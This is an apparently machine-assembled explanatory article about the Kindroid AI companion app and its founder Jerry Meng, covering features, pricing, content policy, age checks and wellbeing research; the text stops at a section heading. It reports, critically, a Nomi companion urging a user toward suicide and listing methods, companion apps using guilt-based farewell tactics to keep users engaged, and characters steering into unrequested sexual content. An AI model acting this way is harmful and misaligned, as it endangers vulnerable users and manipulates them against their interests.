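# Kindroid and Jerry Meng: A Permissive AI Companion App and Its Approach to Safety

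## What is Kindroid, and who is Jerry Meng?

Kindroid is a subscription app in which adults create an AI character and talk with it by text, voice or video. It launched in 2023 and runs on phones and on the web. Its maker is Beautifully Incorporated, a small company whose founder and chief executive is Jerry Meng.

Such a product is usually called a companion chatbot, an AI system that talks like a person, serves a user's social needs and keeps up a relationship over many conversations. People sometimes use ChatGPT this way too, but its developers did not design it for that. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) lists Replika, Character.AI, Candy.AI and Nomi.AI among the apps built for relationships. It also reports a survey by the researcher Walter Pasquarelli, in which nearly 80% of American and British respondents aged 18 to 34 had some experience of chatbots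 for companionship. But under 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate.

### How a companion chatbot works

Kindroid runs on a language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict which words come next. The model by itself has no settled character and keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the app supplies the character and the memory. Each time the user sends a message, the app assembles a text containing a description of the character, some stored facts, the recent conversation and the new message, and passes it to the model. The model generates a continuation, which is all the user sees, as the character's reply.

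Kindroid appears to guide its AI with written instructions, as some other chatbot platforms do. In May 2024 a user copied a company update onto AppleVis' *Kindroid* page, part of a website for blind users of Apple devices, in which the company explained that a new switch for voice calls "effectively adds system directives for the AI". Poe's *Prompt Bots*, a guide for people who build chatbots on the Poe platform, explains that whatever the creator writes goes to the model as a "system message", a set of instructions placed before the conversation. One two-sentence sample tells the model that it is CatBot, which tries to answer questions but gets easily distracted. Hwb's *Character.AI*, a Welsh government guide for families, describes much the same arrangement in a rival app, where a character's personality and background influence its replies and users can pick facts for it to keep permanently.

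Cave's *AI Companions That Remember You* (2026), a guide from a company that sells a competing companion, distinguishes four of the mechanisms called "memory": the context window, which is the part of the current chat available to the model; a list of saved facts; a box that the user fills in; and a profile of the user that the companion builds up over months and brings into the conversation without prompting.

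The last component is a content filter, which is software or training that stops a chatbot from producing certain kinds of text or images. Some services leave it out. Filters sometimes block the wrong things, and one commenter on AppleVis complained that an earlier app had treated harmless messages as adult content. The commenter liked Kindroid because it put no restrictions on messages. The industry calls such a chatbot "unfiltered", meaning that nothing blocks its text by topic. An unfiltered service can still have rules, and Kindroid has some.

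### Writing a Kindroid

The most detailed recent walk-through is AI Girlfriend App Guide's *Kindroid Review* (2026), whose tester paid for a month on 24 November 2026. The site earns referral fees from some of Kindroid's rivals but not from Kindroid. The user chooses a name and gender for the companion, then uploads a picture or generates one, in a photographic or anime style, from a prompt of up to 250 characters. The app drafts a description of the companion's looks from the picture, and the user can correct it.

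The text fields come next and matter most. The personality field takes up to 2,500 characters, or roughly 400 words, and describes who the character is. The greeting, up to 750 characters, opens the conversation. Three more fields are optional. The response directive (250 characters) gives a standing instruction on how to reply, key memories (1,000 characters) hold facts that should always be available, and example messages (750 characters) show how the character talks. The five fields total 5,250 characters. Users who would rather not write can press a button that drafts the personality and greeting, or choose a ready-made character from a community gallery. A notice on the form restricts the app to adults.

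An invented persona shows what these fields do. Suppose a user writes in the personality field: *Marta, 61, retired ferry captain. Dry and blunt. Fond of the user but never flatters.* The response directive reads: *Short sentences. Disagree openly.* The key memories record that the user has rent to pay and often makes decisions late at night. At one in the morning, the user types that they will resign tomorrow without another job lined up. With Marta's description ahead of that message, the likely reply is a curt question about the rent and advice to sleep first. Now suppose the user changes *never flatters* to *adores the user and backs every decision*, and deletes the directive. The likely reply to the same message, from the same model, is now enthusiastic support for resigning.

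The company did not write the bluntness or the applause. It defends leaving content to adult users on the grounds that the user writes the character, and so is largely the source of what the character says.

Diverting Hate's *The Partner Who Cannot Refuse* describes a 2026 test of three companion apps. Researchers gave each companion eight commands in a row, telling it that it had no personality, no opinions and no limits except those the user set. The companions on Character.AI and CrushOn.AI agreed to everything. Kindroid's companion, April, replied "I'm not yours to own." The commands were added to whatever persona April already had, so the resistance may have come from that persona or from the model, and one scenario is not enough to tell which.

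However, one App Store reviewer found that characters would end up in bed with the user no matter how loyal or conservative their descriptions made them. If this is typical, the model tends toward sexual content, and a written persona does not always override that tendency.

### Memory, calls and first messages

Besides the fields the user fills in, Kindroid has several layers of automatic memory. As Cave describes them, a paid "cascaded" layer keeps hundreds to thousands of recent messages available at reduced detail, and a long-term layer recalls older material. A journal holds entries that the app uses when a keyword appears in the chat. Subscribers also get short notes that the app writes about them. Cave ranks Kindroid and Nomi first for automatic recall within a continuing character, and the ranking carries some weight because Cave is a competitor.

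There is little outside testing of Kindroid's memory. AI Girlfriend App Guide's tester mentioned a favourite food and a dog's name, and the app recalled both several messages later. This is a weak test of long-term memory because both facts may still have been in the context window, and the tester did not check recall over weeks. Users' experiences vary. One AppleVis commenter gave up on the app in August 2024 because nothing carried over between conversations. An App Store reviewer described a plot in which the character's wife and her friend each had a baby, and the wife then mistook the two babies for her own twins. The company conceded the weakness in a reply to a reviewer on the App Store. It recommended putting the most important facts in the backstory and key memories, and larger events in the journal, and said it was working on longer memory.

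The company's current App Store listing describes the app's other features. Users can hold live voice calls, interrupt the companion mid-sentence and design a voice from a written description. On video calls, an animated figure lip-syncs and gestures, and users can share their camera or screen. The app generates "selfies" and short video clips of the companion to match the conversation. Users can put several of their own companions into a group chat, or invite friends and their companions into private "Rooms". The companion can also search the web and open links.

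Many of these extras cost credits on top of the subscription. AI Girlfriend App Guide's tester paid five credits for an eight-second video selfie and saw that the animated figure for calls cost 2,500 credits a minute or more.

Kindroid's companions can contact the user first, by message, voice note, selfie or call. The company calls this proactivity, and it changes the relationship more than the other features do. The user decides when and how often the companion makes contact.

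### An early outside account

Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, gave Kindroid some of its first mainstream attention in May 2024. Roose spent a month talking daily to 18 AI friends made on six apps: Nomi, Kindroid, Replika, Character.ai, Candy.ai and EVA. Roose gave each friend a name, a look and a one-paragraph biography; one was a sarcastic social worker from upstate New York who had supposedly known Roose since college. Roose talked to the friends individually and in group chats, including one for critiquing Roose's outfits.

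Roose preferred Nomi and Kindroid, which had more advanced features and seemingly smarter models. He found the experience mildly beneficial overall and never forgot that the friends were software, but he worried that some users might be distracted from their loneliness without being any less alone. Little of this is specific to Kindroid, since the column seldom identifies the app behind a given friend. However, the episode notes for *Meet Kevin's A.I. Friends* (2024), from Hard Fork, the podcast Roose co-hosts, list a guest named Turing, a companion with an interest in Stoic philosophy, as made with Kindroid.

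The column is now out of date. Early in 2024 an AppleVis contributor measured a lag of about twenty seconds in Kindroid's voice calls, and the company has replaced its models several times since. Roose's guess about why companions drift towards romance is less dated. Roose suggested that the models learn from text full of love stories, or that some companies steer users towards romance to keep them engaged.

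### Prices and the end of the free tier

Kindroid lives on subscriptions and add-ons, and the company advertises that it carries no ads. AI Girlfriend App Guide collected these US prices:

| Plan | Web | App stores |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one month | $13.99 | $15.99 |
| Standard, three months | $37.99 | $42.99 |
| Standard, one year | $139.99 | $159.99 |
| Ultra add-on, per month | $24.99 | $28.99 |
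| MAX add-on, per month | $59.99 | $68.99 |

The tester paid the monthly web price in November 2026 and saw the longer web plans at checkout in October. The add-on prices come from an earlier company list, but the App Store column matches what App Pricing Lab's *Kindroid* (2026) recorded on 1 July. MAX requires Ultra and Ultra requires Standard, so a user with all three pays $98.97 a month on the web. The company sells the add-ons, its most expensive plans, only to users who already have a "significant interaction history".

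Prices have risen since the early days, when AppleVis listed a subscription at $9.99 a month, but the free tier has changed more. At the start of 2024, non-paying users received one new message every twenty minutes, up to a maximum of 50. The company later announced unlimited messages for everyone on a simpler model called Lite, in a post dated 24 February and reposted on OpenSimWorld. The year was probably 2025, because the company told an App Store reviewer that its changes that year had made message limits more generous. In the announcement, the company said that better infrastructure had made Lite cheap to run and that it did not want to lose people to other platforms over payment. It also called the offer an experiment.

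The experiment ended on 1 October 2026. New accounts now get one preview of about 50 messages, and then the chat is read-only until the user subscribes.

### The company and its founder

AppleVis dates Kindroid's launch to June 2023, and AppGoblin's *Kindroid* puts the iPhone release in August of that year. There are no reliable public figures for users, staff or revenue. AppGoblin estimates 27,500 monthly users and less than $10,000 in monthly revenue, but only for iPhones, and Kindroid sells the same subscription for less on the web. Spark by MWM's *Kindroid* page describes a store screenshot in which Kindroid advertised reaching one million users. That figure may include everyone who ever opened a free account.

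NeuronFeed, a startup directory, lists Kindroid as having a team of five, an office in Los Angeles, $1 million in early funding and 1.2 million Android downloads, but cites no sources. It also lists 47 adjustable parameters, which seems inconsistent with the handful of text boxes that AI Girlfriend App Guide's tester filled in.

Pear VC, the venture capital firm that backs Kindroid, names Jerry Meng as the app's founder and chief executive and links to its site. An entry titled *Kindroid* in a directory of AI tools credits someone else, but an investor is much more likely to know.

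Before Kindroid, Meng worked at Fanhouse, a site where fans paid creators for access to something like a private account. Weiss (2021) reported in *Fanhouse, An OnlyFans-Esque Platform For Safe-For-Work Content, Raises $1.3 Million* that Meng, a Stanford graduate, founded the company with Jasmine Rice and Khoi Le and served as its chief technology officer. Fanhouse kept 10% of each transaction and allowed no nudity or adult content. The evidence linking Meng to both companies is Zonebourse's *Jerry Meng*, a financial directory entry that lists him at Fanhouse from 2021 and at Kindroid from 2023. Weiss's report doesn't show who set the rules at Fanhouse, so Meng's move from a platform with strict content rules to one with few doesn't show that his views changed.

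Meng's personal aims for Kindroid are hard to document. Pear VC quotes him on the firm's help with recruiting and introductions, not on the product. Kindroid's App Store listing describes the app broadly, as "a virtual friend, a confidant, a mentor", or a character for interactive stories. In the AppleVis entry, a user paraphrases the developers as arguing for unfiltered AI on principle, but does not name Meng.

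## What does Kindroid allow, and how does it defend leaving the choice to adults?

In private text chat, Kindroid lets adults discuss almost anything with a companion, including explicit sex. *Kindroid Review 2026* (Voss, 2026) reports that the company draws only three "red lines": no sexual material involving minors, no imminent self-harm and no real-world harm. This list is Voss's summary, not the wording of the company's terms. Voss tested the app for two weeks in February 2026 for a site that earns money from affiliate links.

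Two of the red lines depend on what the user means. The rule against imminent self-harm presumably still lets people talk about a crisis they went through ten years ago, and the rule against real-world harm distinguishes a murder in a story from help with an actual one. But a user could type the same words with either intent. Someone who asks a companion playing a pharmacist about untraceable poisons may be writing a detective novel, and neither a program nor a human moderator can always tell whether that is the case.

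### Pictures, voices and shared characters

Kindroid allows the most freedom in text. In its FAQ, which a directory of AI tools reproduces, the company describes its AI as "unfiltered for the core language model". That phrase covers the companion's messages but not pictures. One App Store reviewer found no boundaries in conversation but said companions would not send nudity. AI Girlfriend App Guide judged Kindroid less explicit than two rivals, Candy AI and Lovi Dream.

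Some of the restrictions come from Apple and Google rather than from Kindroid or its users. In March 2024 an AppleVis commenter advised people to use the website if they wanted companions to share generated pictures, saying that the app stores' restrictions interfered with even safe ones.

The rules for text also seem to apply to speech. When the company brought back an older language model as an option in May 2024, it said a user's choice of model would apply to both text chat and voice calls. Outside suppliers can add their own limits. One App Store reviewer, for example, uses a custom voice from ElevenLabs, a speech-synthesis company with its own acceptable use policy.

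Sharing content publicly raises a different issue from private chat because it reaches people who did not ask for it. According to the AppleVis entry, users are reminded to obey the law, especially when they post AI-generated content online. The community gallery is also public and, according to the blog RoboRhythms, holds thousands of characters written by users. It is unclear how strictly the company screens those characters.

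### Does the company check private chats?

Accounts conflict on whether Kindroid monitors conversations. Voss writes that it does not actively do so and recommends the app to privacy-conscious users for that reason. On AlternativeTo, a software directory, a user called Breat complained that the Kindroid team had changed its mind and now checked conversations. The comment is undated and links to no announcement. An App Store reviewer listed "now censorship" among the app's faults without describing it.

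Both accounts could be true. "Active monitoring" may mean employees reading chats, and a company can avoid that while still running a classifier, a program that scores text for forbidden content. Kindroid may also have introduced checks after Voss's test. Voss's page also reports that users complain of heavy-handed moderation. That finding comes from an automated analysis of 23 Reddit threads and 15 YouTube reviews, and several of the complaints are about deleted threads and the closing of a grievance channel on the company's Discord server, which users may also call censorship.

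Without an announcement from the company to settle it, the conflict remains unresolved, and so do the date, scope and penalties of any checks.

The company's privacy promises do not settle the question either. Kindroid states in its FAQ that chats are private and encrypted and that it does not sell user data. Encryption protects messages from outsiders in transit and in storage, but the language model has to process the text of a message to answer it, so Kindroid's systems can run other programs on the same text. The blog RoboRhythms reports that the company stores conversations and uses them to improve its models. The first claim is almost certainly right, because a companion could not otherwise recall old chats, but the blog is a weak source for the second.

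A promise not to look at users' chats also makes the company's rule on imminent self-harm hard to enforce. If no person or program examines the chats, the company will learn that a user is in danger only when somebody reports it. Examining them would leave users with less privacy than many of them thought they were paying for. Any operator with such a rule faces this trade-off, and laws such as California's SB 243 now limit how far it can favor privacy.

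### The company's argument

The case for leaving content to adults is scattered across several places. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Kindroid's model is "neutrally aligned", and nothing filters its text.
2. The model does not bring up unethical content independently.
3. What the model writes depends on what the user writes.
4. Restricting a language model's vocabulary damages it, much as a lobotomy damages a person.
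5. Adults are entitled to decide what they discuss in private.
6. Therefore adults, and not the company, should decide what their companions may say.

Meng made none of these statements under his own name. The claims about neutrality, unethical content and user input come from the company's FAQ. The directory that reproduces the FAQ gets the founder's name wrong, but VideoSDK carries its answers on trials and privacy in nearly the same words, so both probably copied Kindroid's site. The lobotomy comparison is second-hand, from the AppleVis contributor, who attributed it to the developers in early 2024. The argument also needs an implicit claim about what adults are entitled to, because the other claims only describe the software.

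"Neutrally aligned" is not a standard technical term. Aligning a model means training it to behave in line with somebody's aims, and the company presumably means the user's. SimilarLabs' *Kindroid AI*, another directory page, describes it as alignment "focused on your needs without imposed restrictions". A model that follows the user's aims is neutral between users, but it puts a user's wishes ahead of that user's good when the two conflict.

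### How much does the user control?

The company applied its claim about user input to a complaint on the App Store. A reviewer wanted to play the heroine of a story but could not move it beyond a scene in a car, and had the same trouble with three different characters. The company replied that the likely cause was the reviewer's setup or way of interacting, and suggested adjusting the "dynamism" setting for more varied responses. This may have been correct, since the same person wrote to all three characters and may have steered them the same way. But the problem could equally come from the model the characters share.

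Other evidence points more clearly to the model. The reviewer who found no nudity also noticed that characters constantly leaned on door frames, even in a scene at a swimming pool, and kept repeating the phrase "whatever this is". The user is unlikely to have asked for this. Such patterns come from a model's training text and the company's later adjustments. If the model can add these details unprompted, it can add other things too, and the same reviewer's complaint that characters were too easy to seduce suggests that it does.

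Research on other chatbots supports part of the company's claim. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) is an audit that estimates how likely chatbots are to respond in given ways, such as with advice or warmth, to people in vulnerable conversations. On Character.AI and Replika, the content of the conversation changed the responses more than the user's characteristics did. A user's attachment also made a difference, but not always in the same direction. When users described distress about something outside the chat, Replika was 28 percentage points more likely to give advice to those with a strong bond to their companion. When users sought help from GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, it was 19 points less likely to give advice to strongly bonded users and offered them more warmth. These results are exploratory and several of the groups were small, but they suggest that the developer's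 model determines how a chatbot responds to the user's input.

The claim is even harder to defend when companions write first. The user controls the timing but does not write the message. Past conversations and the persona influence it, so the user still has some input, though less directly than when the companion replies to something they wrote.

The FAQ's claim that the model does not raise unethical content on its own is the company's assurance about its own product. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, warns in *Chai AI* that sexual and violent themes may appear unprompted on Chai, a rival uncensored app. Chai's users often talk to characters written by strangers, which makes surprises more likely. The warning shows what can happen on an uncensored service, but it would be unfair to assume that Kindroid has the same problem to the same degree.

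The company could accept all of this and reply that its defense never required the user to be the sole author. Users can rewrite the persona, and they can regenerate a message they dislike with a suggestion for changing it, which gives them far more control than a reader has over a novel. This is a good answer for most content, because a user can fix a clumsy or tasteless message in a few seconds. But users can make these corrections only after reading the message, and only if they are in a state to want them.

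### Do filters damage the model?

The lobotomy comparison conflates two ways of restricting a chatbot, and only the first resembles brain surgery. A developer can train the model further until it avoids certain subjects, which changes the model itself and may affect its writing on other subjects. Or the developer can leave the model alone and have a separate program check each message before the user sees it.

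The worry about training has some support. According to TBPN Digest's *Eugenia Kuyda on Replika's 12-year journey, the loneliness epidemic* (2025), Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, found closed commercial models unusable for companionship because of excessive reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more frequent. Developers use it to make models polite and helpful as well as to make them refuse things, so Kuyda's complaint is about more than censorship.

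Users also call a model "lobotomized" when filters may not be to blame. In *Lobotomized Character.ai Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like*, a Character.AI user told 404 Media that a new model felt "lobotomized" and generic, narrating action without joining in the dialogue. Character.AI had added content restrictions in the same period, but it had also replaced several popular models. The article connects the app's decline to the cost of running AI, and a cheaper model can seem duller even without filters.

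Separate checking programs have a different weakness. They make mistakes, which is a reason to limit what they check for. Kindroid has only three red lines, which it could in principle enforce this way without changing the model's personality.

### Replika and the harm of sudden restriction

The best evidence that restrictions can hurt people comes from Replika, a rival app. In February 2023, shortly after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, Replika stopped its companions from taking part in erotic roleplay. Companions that had been affectionate for months or years began to deflect. Users took the change seriously enough to share suicide prevention resources, according to Know Your Meme's *Replika AI Shuts Down Erotic Role Play Community Shares Suicide Prevention Resources*. In March the company restored the feature for people who had joined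 before February. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, found that users felt their companion was no longer the same one. Those who felt this were more likely to mourn the old version and to value the new one less.

The episode helps Kindroid's case because it shows that a content rule that looks cautious from outside can cause distress. But it is a stronger argument against abrupt changes than against limits, because the users were grieving over an unannounced change to a companion they already had. An app that had never offered erotic roleplay could not have harmed them in this way.

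It also counts against the idea that the user is in charge. One commenter on the Know Your Meme page wrote that customers do not own even what they pay for, and that it "can be taken away from you at any moment". The same is true of Kindroid. In May 2024, the company responded considerately to this problem by offering an older model, so people could keep the version they were used to. But it promised to support old models only while they remained practical to maintain and enough people used them, and it would not promise to keep them permanently. Voss reports recent complaints that updates have wiped companions' memories.

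### Does consent cover a crisis?

Even if the premises about the model were all true, it would be doubtful whether a choice users make when they feel well should still bind them when they are in distress. The user who rewrote Marta, the retired ferry captain, to back every decision wanted her to approve of leaving a job. Taken literally, the instruction also covers suicide, but the user was not asking her to approve of that.

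In Stanford Law School's *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies*, one contributor doubts more generally that disclosures and consent are meaningful or fair with AI companions, since they shift responsibility to users while creating only "a sense of autonomy". The contributor does not want a wholesale ban but proposes watching for signs of unhealthy use, chiefly the time people spend with a companion. Kindroid, by contrast, requires heavy use before people can buy its add-ons. This may spare newcomers an expensive mistake, but it also means that the customers who spend the most are among its heaviest users.

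Minh Luong, who developed a smaller rival called OpenCharacter, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that all the incentives favour designs that keep people on the app longer. Kindroid's incentives are a little more mixed, because a subscriber on a flat fee costs more to serve the more they chat, but attachment helps to sell renewals, credits and add-ons. The company still has a financial interest in the choices it says it leaves to adults.

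Defenders of user autonomy can reasonably reply that people in distress are still adults, and that many of them want to talk to someone who will not change the subject. A companion that becomes distant when a user mentions suicide may leave that person more alone, as Replika's users felt when their companions became distant for other reasons. Strict rules can also send people to other apps. Meetali Jain, whose organisation Tech Justice Law represents families in cases against chatbot companies, described to the Bureau "a race to the bottom" among small competitors taking in Character.AI's former users. Jain was criticising those competitors, but the remark also shows that one company's restrictions do not remove the demand.

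A case involving Nomi, one of the two apps Roose preferred, tests this reply. In February 2025, Eileen Guo of MIT Technology Review reported on Al Nowatzki, who liked to probe the limits of chatbots and had no intention of harming himself. When a roleplay turned to suicide, his Nomi companion encouraged him to kill himself and suggested methods. A second companion, left on its default settings, did the same and later encouraged him again in messages he had not prompted. Nowatzki asked the company to stop such conversations or at least display a crisis line. A representative answered that the company took suicide seriously but did not want to censor its AI's "language and thoughts". The company later argued that crude word blocks have severe consequences of their own, and said it preferred to teach the AI to listen and care.

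The company was right about word blocks, but Nowatzki's complaint was that his companion had urged him to kill himself, not that it had discussed suicide. An operator can let people talk about wanting to die for as long as they like and still prevent the companion from recommending suicide. Such a rule takes away nothing that a calm adult would be likely to want. The default settings also matter, because they make it hard to blame a persona the user wrote.

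Kindroid's red line on imminent self-harm, if Voss reports it correctly, protects users from their own decisions. The other two red lines are compatible with letting adults do as they like in private, because they protect third parties. So Kindroid accepts that a user's consent is not always enough, and it disagrees with its critics about how early the company should step in. Waiting until self-harm is imminent means stepping in late, because a companion can spend weeks agreeing with a user that life is hopeless before anything in the chat meets that description.

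## How does Kindroid deal with minors and with users' wellbeing?

Kindroid's argument for leaving content up to users applies only to adults, so it depends on keeping children off the app. The company sets the minimum age at 18 and states this at the bottom of the form where users write a companion's personality.

### Age ratings and age checks

The App Store now rates Kindroid 18+, which matches the company's rule. An older US listing, from no later than April 2025, rated it 17+. Kindroid may have had no part in the change, because Apple dropped its 17+ category in 2025 and added one for 18+. Google Play still rated the app "Mature 17+" in March 2026, according to App Pricing Lab.

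Apple also publishes short content descriptions, based on a questionnaire that developers fill in. The older US listing described Kindroid's sexual content and nudity as "infrequent/mild", and a 2026 App Store listing for the United Arab Emirates also describes such content as infrequent. This is accurate for Kindroid's pictures but not for its text chat, where adults can have explicit conversations as often as they like. A parent who relied on the description would underestimate how sexually explicit the app can be.

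An app store's age rating can stop a child from installing an app if a parent has turned on the phone's content restrictions. The rating has no effect on Kindroid's website, which offers the same companions.

As of late 2026, self-declaration is the only age check by Kindroid itself for which there is any evidence. RoboRhythms' *Kindroid Is the Most Customizable AI Companion App. Here’s My Review* found that users certify their own age when they sign up, with no meaningful verification. The review is undated, but it describes a free tier, so it predates October 2026. AI Girlfriend App Guide's tester, who listed the steps for building a companion in November 2026, did not mention proof of age either. That tester paid in US dollars, though, and Kindroid could be asking for more in other countries. Kindroid told Reuters that it planned to comply with Australia's new age-check codes but did not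 explain how, according to *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026).

Some rivals do more. JanitorAI, a chatbot site that also serves adult content, checks users' ages in three countries. According to its *Age Verification for Australia, Brazil and the UK*, the site identifies visitors from those countries by IP address and requires them to prove their age to k-ID, an outside company that can use an identity document or a selfie. JanitorAI learns only whether the person is over 18. Users elsewhere notice no change, and a teenager in Australia could presumably avoid the check by hiding their location with a VPN.

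### Why the age limit matters more on a permissive app

A 14-year-old who lies about their age on Kindroid gets the same text chat as an adult, whereas a chatbot with strict content filters would still block most sexual material.

It also undermines one of the company's three red lines, the ban on sexual material involving minors. If the 14-year-old writes a sexual roleplay between two characters aged thirty, nothing in the text breaks the rule, so neither the model nor a classifier would flag it on that basis. Yet a child is taking part in a sexual conversation. The company can't fully enforce the ban by checking what users write about, because it also needs to know how old they are.

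Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a language model had classified as probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. The posters described comfort, recognition and a chance to rehearse difficult conversations, but also dependence, disruption at school and companions that drifted into romantic or sexual roles they hadn't asked for. They felt guilt or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and distress, so the study can't show how common these problems are, and nobody verified the posters' ages.

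Nobody has published a figure for how many children use Kindroid. eSafety, the Australian regulator, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in 2026 and found that 8% had used an AI companion, which it estimates is about 200,000 children nationally. Most of the children who had used one had used Character.AI. Only about six of the children surveyed (0.3%) had used Nomi, the app most like Kindroid. A small paid app like Kindroid may therefore have few underage users, but any it has would get the full adult service.

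Stronger age assurance reduces adults' privacy. Someone who uses Kindroid for private sexual conversations has good reason not to send anyone a passport, and an arrangement like JanitorAI's only means trusting a different company. But the autonomy argument depends on an effective age limit, so an operator that wants to do without content filters has more reason than its stricter competitors to accept that loss of privacy.

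### What the Australian regulator found at four rivals

In October 2025 the regulator eSafety required Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI to explain how they had protected children between July and September of that year. Kindroid was not among them. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, which eSafety published in March 2026, cautions that other services may be doing better or worse. The findings are therefore evidence about the industry's habits, not about Kindroid.

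None of the four had robust age assurance. They relied on app store ratings, self-declaration or both, much as Kindroid seems to. They differed more on other points:

| Service | Directed users to help when it detected self-harm in prompts | Gaps in checking for harmful content | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Yes | None in the key findings | Age assurance in Australia; no open-ended chat for under-18s |
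| Nomi | No | Inputs and outputs, on some models | Better detection of self-harm and child abuse material made or planned; promised further age assurance |
| Chai | No | Outputs, on some models | Chat now requires a subscription; some harmful prompts redirected |
| Chub AI | No | Inputs and outputs, on some models | Withdrew from Australia |

Nomi and Chub AI also had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation. Kindroid's staffing is unknown, but a startup directory lists a team of five. If that is right, Kindroid would struggle to spare many people for this work.

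The result for Nomi is the most troubling because the company had already been warned. Al Nowatzki's request for a crisis line became public in February 2025, but Nomi was still not directing users to help between July and September. The company's objection to censorship can't explain this, because pointing someone to a helpline doesn't require censoring the companion.

Counts of user complaints are a poor guide to which service is safer. Character.AI confirmed 642 reports about self-harm in those three months, and Nomi confirmed two. Character.AI is far bigger, but eSafety also counted only reports of content that broke a company's own terms, and Nomi's terms did not specifically prohibit instructions for suicide or self-harm. A permissive company can therefore have few confirmed reports partly because its terms prohibit less.

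Chai's move to subscriptions resembles Kindroid's decision to end its free tier. eSafety welcomed the changes at all four companies, and a paywall probably turns some children away. But many teenagers have a bank card, and Kindroid still offers new accounts a free preview.

Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, reports a $10 million bid for assets that include the Character.AI app and its stored conversations. The deal depends on transferring those conversations without asking users for consent again. Any operator that stores chats and relies on users to state their own age may be storing children's secrets without knowing it, and might one day sell them.

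### What the company has said about loneliness and dependence

Kindroid has published little on loneliness, dependence or mental health, and Meng does not seem to have discussed them publicly. The company's marketing comes closest to a position. In its older US listing, Kindroid offered "a digital friend so realistic, it feels like conversing with a human", and it still suggests using a companion as a confidant. However, it does not promise in its listings to relieve loneliness or treat any condition, and it lists the app under entertainment. This is more restrained than the industry norm, since eSafety describes companions as products marketed as "an antidote to loneliness".

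The marketing has also become less romantic. On Google Play in March 2026, the company was still inviting people to chat about anything from the news to "sharing a romantic moment". The Emirati listing now has "exploring creative scenarios" in place of that phrase, and refers to interactive fiction instead of roleplaying. The current US listing also refers to interactive stories and does not mention romance, so local sensitivities may not explain the changes.

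Customers write about their attachment more openly. One App Store reviewer spends "literal hours" messaging a companion and is happy to do so. Another talked to a companion called Pepper for nearly three hours and found it easy to forget that she was a chatbot. A third, after almost a year of near-daily use, advised others to let a companion inspire their creativity rather than do everything for them. These reviewers are enthusiasts who chose to write, so they can't be taken to represent users in general.

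They do seem unusual. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* surveyed 404 regular users of AI companions and found that just 15% logged on every day and more than 90% kept their sessions under an hour. Only 12% were drawn to the apps to cope with loneliness, and 14% used them to discuss personal issues and mental health.

### Do companions help lonely people?

The clearest evidence of benefit comes from Julian De Freitas and colleagues, who also studied Replika's update. In experiments they published in 2025, talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Loneliness also fell in a further study of people who used a companion daily for a week. Feeling heard appeared to explain much of the effect. But a week is short, and Kindroid sells its memory features to people who want a relationship lasting months or years.

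A longer trial gives more cause for concern. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more tended to end up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whichever version they had.

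This does not prove that heavy use makes people lonely. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation but let participants decide how long to talk, so lonelier people may simply have talked more. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot. ChatGPT is not sold as a companion, and MIT Media Lab notes that only a small group of the participants had emotional or personal conversations with it. The link might be stronger on an app built for attachment, or weaker if such an app is better at making people feel heard.

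In another 2025 paper, De Freitas and colleagues found a more direct kind of harm in how AI companions respond when users say goodbye. They examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps, and more than a third of the replies used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In controlled chats with American adults, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and people stayed out of curiosity or anger more than enjoyment. One app in the sample, Flourish, used no such tactics.

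None of these experiments tested Kindroid. Diverting Hate's researchers included a Kindroid companion in their test of commands, but they recorded its replies and did not measure anyone's wellbeing.

### First messages and locked add-ons

Two of Kindroid's design choices look different in light of this research. The first is proactivity, the feature that lets a companion start a conversation. Someone who lives alone may welcome a morning message, and a person who struggles to reach out when low might benefit from a companion that reaches out first. The user also sets the frequency, which is a better design than letting the company decide.

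But the farewell experiments show how effectively a well-aimed message can bring back someone who meant to stop. A proactive companion has many more chances to send one, because it can write hours after the user has left. No one has published a study of what Kindroid's companions say in these messages. "I hope the interview went well" and "You've been ignoring me" would both count as proactive, and a user who chooses three messages a day is choosing only how many to receive, not which kind. Someone who picks a high frequency during a good month will also get the same number of messages in a bad one, unless they change the setting.

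The other choice is to lock Kindroid's expensive add-ons until users have spent some time on the app. AI Girlfriend App Guide's tester saw a note beside Ultra saying that it "unlocks once you've used Kindroid a bit more", and the company's help page specifies a history of "chatting and calling". Because Kindroid generally gives no refunds, the lock protects newcomers from an expensive mistake.

A waiting period would prevent that mistake just as well. Kindroid instead requires a certain amount of use, which gives customers who want Ultra a reason to chat and call more than they otherwise would. The company may only want buyers to know the product first, and "a bit more" may mean a few evenings. It does not seem to publish the threshold, so it is hard to judge how strong the incentive is. Even a low threshold gives people a reason to use the app more, and in Fang and colleagues' trial the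 heaviest users were the loneliest.

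## What do SB 243 and similar laws require of Kindroid?

Kindroid has had specific legal duties in California since 1 January 2026, when SB 243 took effect. The law does not restrict adults' sexual conversations with their companions, but it does require a crisis protocol for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to help. Users cannot opt out of this protocol. A second California law takes effect on 1 January 2027, after which Kindroid will probably no longer be able to take users' word that they are adults.

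### Does SB 243 cover Kindroid?

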